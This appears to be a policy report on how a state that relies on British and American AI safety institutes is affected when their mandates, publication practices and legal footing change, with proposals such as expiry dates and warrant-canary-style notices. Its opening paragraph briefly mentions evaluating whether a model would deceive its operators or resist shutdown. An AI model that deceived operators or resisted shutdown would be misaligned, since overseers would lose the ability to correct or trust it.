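The state's rule would have failed on its first day because it was based on the work described in the institutes' remits rather than the work they had published. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had no section on bias, and the UK institute had announced no study of it on its blog in the previous year. Both reports covered software and AI development, which has some bearing on loss of control, but neither had a section on whether the model would deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

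The table lists the conditions that fail at each date. A risk counts as a coverage failure if the institute did not test for it or had no instruction to do so. It counts as a disclosure failure if the institute seems to have tested for it but a foreign ministry could not see a result for the model it wanted to buy.

| Date | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Coverage: no bias result, no direct test of loss of control. Disclosure: biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet withheld | Coverage: no bias result, no direct test of loss of control |
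| After 14 February 2025 | The same, except that ministers have now excluded bias as a focus | The same. Continuity is in doubt, because the president has repealed the 2023 order |
| After 3 June 2025 | Coverage: bias. Disclosure: biology results mostly describe trends across many models | Coverage: bias and loss of control, both missing from Lutnick's instructions. Disclosure: no biology results for new American models |
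| After June 2026 | Coverage: bias. Disclosure: biology, as before. Continuity: access to new American models becomes uncertain | Coverage: the same. Disclosure: officials reportedly halt publication, though two reports appear in July |
| November 2026 | Coverage: bias. Disclosure: biology, as before. Continuity: access restored, with no public guarantee | Coverage: the same. Disclosure: nothing new since July. Independence: unclear who approves findings |

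No model would have met the rule at any of these dates, because neither institute seems to have published a test of whether a named frontier model discriminates. The US centre did ask American models about Chinese politics in 2025, but a ministry could not use the answers to judge whether a model treats job applicants fairly. The British decision to exclude bias therefore removed this state's prospect of getting such a test, rather than a test it already had.

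Suppose the government notices its mistake and shortens the rule to biology and cyber. Under the shorter rule, its ministries could have bought the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, because the US centre had published results on both subjects. The renaming of the British institute would not have changed that.

The shorter rule would have begun to fail after the US institute became a centre with a new mandate in June 2025. Lutnick had kept biosecurity and cybersecurity on the centre's list, so it seemed likely to keep covering both. But the centre stopped publishing full reports on American models, and those reports had included the biology results. A ministry looking for results on GPT-5 that autumn could have found its cyber scores in the centre's DeepSeek comparison, but no biology scores.

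The position improved for a while in July 2026, even though officials had reportedly halted publication a month earlier, when the GLM-5.2 report included cyber scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The report also compared how readily American models and GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions. The testers ran that comparison with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, which are the conditions a ministry would want to know about. But CAISI explained that the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are accurate. That evidence could have been enough for a lenient official to approve both models, but a strict one would have asked for a test of what the models could actually help someone do.

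By November newer models were on sale, and neither official would have had enough information. The UK institute had published its results on GPT-6 Astra's conduct in September, but it did not publish its evaluation of the model's ability to break into a hardened network until 1 December.

The US centre's shift away from reports on American models mattered most to this state, and the change that ministers announced most clearly mattered least. Lutnick had not announced the US shift in his statement.

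The shorter rule has another defect, which no institute could fix. It requires someone to have tested the model but does not require a good result, so a model that answered every dangerous question in the test would still qualify.

### Changes that a relying state may not notice

When Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's mandate, foreign officials could read his announcement the same day and decide whether to write to the institute, commission a test at home or amend their own country's rules. They could respond in the same way to Lutnick's list of tasks for the US institute.

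She cannot respond this way to a finding that an institute keeps secret, because she does not know it exists. The UK institute did disclose that it was withholding biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a foreign government knew what to ask for. The US centre was less helpful, giving a total of more than 40 evaluations without identifying the unpublished ones. In the text of their Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes give an average score for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, so a buyer cannot tell from it which products to worry about.

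The new American testing process is even more closed. The Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release key documents about the unpublished testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If an American group with a lawsuit and an agreement could not get them, a foreign ministry probably has little chance. Officials could change the tests or the threshold next year without anyone outside knowing.

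A little probability shows why silence is so difficult to interpret. Suppose an institute tests every new model and issues a warning only when it finds a serious flaw. Let *q* be the share of models with such a flaw, *d* the chance that the testers find it, and *p* the chance that officials let them publish. Then the probability that a model has a serious flaw, given that no warning appears, is

q(1 − dp) / [q(1 − dp) + (1 − q)].

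In an invented example, 20% of models have a serious flaw (*q*), and the institute detects the flaw in 90% of those models (*d*). If the institute always publishes its warnings, a model without one has about a 2% chance of a serious flaw, so the lack of a warning is very reassuring. If officials block half the warnings, the chance rises to 12%. If they block all of them, it is 20%, the same as if nobody had tested the model.

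These cases can look alike from abroad for a long time. The relying state sees fewer warnings whether officials are blocking some of them or models have become safer. It cannot work out *p* from the published record, because the record leaves out the blocked warnings it would need to count. A state that trusted the institute fully while officials blocked half its warnings would underestimate the danger about fivefold.

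The best defence is to give an institute's silence no weight and require a published result for each model. The invented purchasing rule has other faults, but it does require this, so approvals of new models would have stopped when the reports did, which is inconvenient but safe. A state could also ask whether an institute has tested a model, even if the institute cannot share its findings, since a refusal to answer would also be informative.

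The institutes could make their omissions easier to spot. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the US centre add a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified process. If the centre also announced in advance which models and risks that tier would cover, a missing result would be obvious. Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal for negotiated guarantees of model access would not solve this problem, because a state can have full use of a model and still not know what the testers found.

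None of these precautions would reveal a result altered before publication. Someone would have to repeat the test to detect the change, and most relying states cannot do that for an unreleased model. Joint reports offer some protection, because an official in one country who wanted to change a finding would also have to persuade the testers in the other.

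## Laws and agreements that could protect a relying state

Peter Kyle narrowed the UK institute's remit in a press release, and Howard Lutnick rewrote the US centre's in a written statement. Neither needed a vote, because no act of Parliament or Congress had created either body or defined its work. The UK institute is a unit inside the technology ministry. The US centre began as the Commerce Department's response to an executive order, and Congress had still not formally authorised it in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

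Congress provided the centre with $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's mandate changed while its funding stayed level, because an annual appropriation can keep an office open without setting its duties. If a statute listed the duties, a minister or president would have to persuade the legislature to remove them.

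### Three American proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort in the House to write the centre into law. He told a hearing in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, agreed that Congress should codify the centre but wanted it to concentrate on standards.

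According to MeriTalk, a Senate committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law, and two Republican and two Democratic senators reintroduced it in February 2026. The other two proposals followed in June.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Senate bill, 26 February 2026 | House bill, 18 June 2026 | House discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
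| Money for the centre | No figure in the section on the centre | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 |
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main duties | Voluntary best practices, test methods, assessments and content labelling | Voluntary tests for security risks, and assessments of American and adversaries' models | Evaluations, security guidelines and licensing of outside auditors |
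| Status in early December 2026 | Not law; went to a Senate committee in February | Not law; approved by a House committee in June | Split into 11 bills |

The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the centre 17 functions. Some are close to its present work, such as assessing AI systems and examining safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Others have little to do with frontier models, such as listing occupations that need training. The centre would also coordinate with institutes in allied countries and develop ways to label synthetic content, a subject NIST dropped from its agreement with outside partners in 2025.

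The Great American AI Act was a much larger package. Obernolte drafted it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and took its text on the centre from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre would have licensed the private organisations that audit frontier developers, which Transformer calls a "regulator-adjacent" role. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, and most Democrats found that ban too broad.

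Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the authors had split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that Republicans were still trying to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

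Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the package's separate bill on frontier safety and might go ahead without Obernolte. The split between them concerns state laws and developers' duties more than the centre itself. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously on 25 June, so a similar bill has a fair chance of returning whichever party writes it.

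### What the House bill would fix

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most advanced of the three and the most useful for judging what a statute would do. Its 22 June text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. It would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

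Under the bill, the centre's director would have a duty to evaluate AI systems from both the United States and its adversaries. Lutnick gave the centre a similar task in 2025, but a later secretary could cancel it with another statement. Cancelling the statutory duty would take an act of Congress, and foreign governments would probably have months to follow the debate.

The bill would also give the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council. The president's June 2026 order on testing did not name the centre. The director would not gain a vote, but other officials would find it harder to overlook the people who had run the tests.

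The House text does not include opposing foreign regulation among the centre's duties, which for a relying state is an improvement on Lutnick's list. But the centre would still have to support American leadership in AI, and its director could take any further action needed for that purpose, so the bill would not clearly forbid lobbying against another country's rules.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which limits later spending bills but does not provide the money. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. That amount would double the centre's appropriation but would still be less than a quarter of the UK institute's annual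 budget.

The text also limits the centre to 15 specialists hired outside the normal federal rules, who can be paid up to the vice president's salary. Kratsios told the House committee in July that the government struggles to compete with private employers for people who can test models. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove this limit too, but again withdrew it.

### What a statute would leave open

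Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation when he thinks it appropriate, so the bill would not have prevented the halt to public reports in 2026. A director could have replied that the decision was his, but he would have been arguing with officials close to the president, and the commerce secretary could have replaced him. The bill sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal, so Collin Burns could still have lost the job after four days.

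Congress could try to make the director harder to dismiss, but that protection might not survive a court challenge. The Federation of American Scientists lists *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, among the decisions that constrain the independence of federal agencies.

The confidentiality rules could make the present imbalance in publication permanent. The centre could not publish information that a company had provided for its tests without the company's consent. This restriction would cover much of what the centre learns from unreleased American models, but little of what it learns from Chinese open-weight ones. Even with a legal guarantee that the centre would keep testing American models, a foreign ministry could still see reports only on Chinese ones.

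Foreign institutes would benefit more than foreign ministries, because the House text lets the director share information and exchange staff with "a center or institute similar to the Center" in any country that is not an adversary. Canada and Singapore would qualify, but a country without an institute would not, which is a good reason for even a small state to set one up. The Senate bill is stricter, because it allows only the company and the centre to see a company's confidential material. The UK institute and other American agencies could not see it, although the centre could release combined data with the companies' identities removed.

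The centre's coverage could also change. Its director would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems the law covers, working with the intelligence director, CISA and others, and could update it later. The text lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but does not name bias or loss of control. Because the director would have to publish the definition, foreign governments could at least see when the scope changed.

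Finally, the law would expire five years after taking effect. A relying state could plan around it much more easily than around an office that a secretary can redesign at short notice, but should not treat it as permanent.

Companies could also still refuse to take part. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible extension of another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would largely solve the American government's access problem but would do little for other countries, because an intelligence agency would hold the results.

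Lawmakers could write a stronger statute, modelled on the one that governs Britain's economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility. The office must publish its reports and has complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. A similar law for AI testers could let them withhold dangerous details but require them to announce when they have done so. Someone would still have to enforce it. Officials took down the annual reports of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office even though the office had a legal duty to put them online.

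### The promised British legislation

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. Three months later, he changed the institute's name and remit without any such law.

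The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still did not list a bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. The committee can press ministers to respond but cannot make them legislate.

A bill of the kind the committee wants would probably deal with discrimination, which Kyle left out of the institute's work. But Parliament could create a regulator to supervise how British organisations use AI without changing the legal status of the institute, which tests models before their release. The institute would then remain inside a ministry, and ministers could change its mandate again with a press release.

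Kyle's proposal of November 2024 would have done more for states that rely on the institute. It would have made the institute an arm's-length body with its own board and legal duties, and its binding agreements would have stopped a company from leaving the institute out of its testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But a British law cannot force the US government to let a model leave the United States. If the US government told a company to withhold a model from the institute, the company might have to choose which country's law to break, and it would very likely obey its own country's.

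### Terms a relying state could seek

A relying state has no vote on these bills, but it can ask an institute for written terms and set conditions on how it uses the results. Four terms would address most of the problems of 2025 and 2026.

Notice of a change in scope would be the easiest protection for the institute to offer. It could promise to write to its foreign partners 90 days before it stops testing for a listed risk or changes who approves publication. In February 2025, this would have given a state time to arrange its own tests for bias. Ministers would want an exception for emergencies, and they might ignore a non-binding promise. Even if they did, the partner would know that something had changed.

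Access to methods and underlying results would let a state check a finding instead of taking it on trust. At a minimum, the state needs to know the exact model version, the number of attempts, the score on each group of tasks, and which safeguards were on, but it does not need the questions about pathogens. The institute would have to agree on this access with developers in advance, because the UK–US memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts, and a company that has already been promised secrecy has little reason to give it up.

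A relying state would also need the right to disclose that testing has stopped. Otherwise, confidentiality rules might prevent a ministry that had learned of a halt from telling its own hospitals and banks. The institute could help by confirming every month which models it had tested, without giving results, so that the state would not take silence to mean that testing had found no problems. Some internet companies do something similar with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret government order. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one.

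The last term is an expiry date on the state's own acceptance of a result, which the state can set without anyone else's consent. Under a purchasing rule, the state could accept a test of one model version for six months, and end the acceptance sooner if the developer changes the model or the institute stops testing for that risk. Results on safeguards should expire sooner than results on capabilities, since one new jailbreak can make safeguard results obsolete. Accepting all of a company's future models would be much riskier. The UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the newest models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months.

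The Seoul Statement of Intent, the international network's mission statement and the official summary of the UK–US memorandum commit no one to any of these terms. The network's agreement that evaluators should explain their work in enough detail for others to repeat it comes closest to providing access to methods, but it is advice about good practice and gives no government a right to the data. None of the three texts covers notice or announcing that tests have stopped. The expiry date belongs in the relying state's own rules anyway.

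Small states could offer test questions in languages such as Swahili or Quechua in return. The British and American institutes probably have few staff who can write good ones. A state that supplied these tests would have a better claim to the full results than one that only asked to read them.

### The catalogue of software flaws

Foreigners have relied on American technical bodies for much longer in cybersecurity than in AI. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a German hospital, an Indian software company and an American agency know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with CISA.

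On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. A break in service would have affected security teams around the world, because their scanning tools and warnings use the catalogue's numbers. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. The same week, board members announced a new foundation meant to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government.

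The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database on 13 May 2025, soon after the scare. An EU directive of 2022 had already ordered ENISA to build one. Europe had an alternative in 2025 because its legislators had started work more than two years before they needed it, but it was only a partial alternative because the European database also draws on CVE records.

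The contract extension prevented the immediate break, but foreign users had two other protections that would have made a longer one easier to survive. Anyone can copy the catalogue's past records, so a lapse would not have erased them. More than 400 organisations in many countries, mostly software companies and security bodies, can also assign the numbers, so much of the expertise was already outside MITRE.

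A halt in AI testing would be harder to notice and make up for than a halt in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A security researcher can look for flaws in any program she can buy, but an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. Old CVE records also stay useful for as long as people run old software, while reports on AI models go out of date much faster. Most importantly, users would have noticed within days if new CVE numbers had stopped appearing, whereas an institute that publishes a few reports a year could stop work for months before anyone abroad was sure it had.

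Congress is considering something closer to a CVE catalogue for AI. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, with a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). If NIST opened the database to everyone, states without testers could learn about problems that users find after release. The database would depend on one government's funding, as CVE did in April 2025, so other countries would be wise to keep copies from the first day.

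### The EU–US data transfer decision

Under European law, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission finds that the country gives the data essentially equivalent protection. The Commission made that finding in July 2023 for American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. It relied on an executive order in which President Biden limited surveillance by American intelligence agencies, and partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was to review how the agencies applied the limits.

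In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. The one remaining member was too few for a quorum, so the board could not carry out most of its formal work. Congress had established the board by statute as an independent agency, a stronger legal position than any of the current bills would give the AI centre, but the statute did not keep its members in their posts.

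Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already challenged the Commission's decision in court. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It judged the decision on the facts and law of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, so the dismissals of 2025 could not make the decision unlawful. The court also stressed that the Commission must keep watching American law and can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if protection weakens. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, at the end of October 2025, but the appeal does not suspend the decision.

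Europeans were protected because the decision to rely on the United States was their own. The Commission had published what it was relying on, had a legal duty to review it, and could withdraw its acceptance without asking the United States. Citizens could challenge that acceptance in a European court, and the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier transfer schemes, in 2015 and 2020. Companies could also use standard contract terms approved by the Commission instead, although those take more work and can face similar legal doubts.

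These protections were not automatic. The Commission left the decision in place after the board lost its quorum, and the court's ruling did not require otherwise. A fixed expiry date would have forced the Commission to review the decision. Its 2021 decision on data transfers to the United Kingdom was set to lapse after four years unless renewed, but its decision on the United States had no such date. A state that accepts foreign AI tests could put a similar expiry date on its acceptance.

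The comparison with AI testing is weakest on bargaining power. The EU could stop the flow of European data that American companies wanted, but a small state that stops accepting the US centre's results takes nothing from the United States. Europeans could also detect a change more easily, because their lawyers could read the executive order and count the members left on the board. An official in Nairobi or Santiago would need to see the tests to know whether American testing has become weaker.
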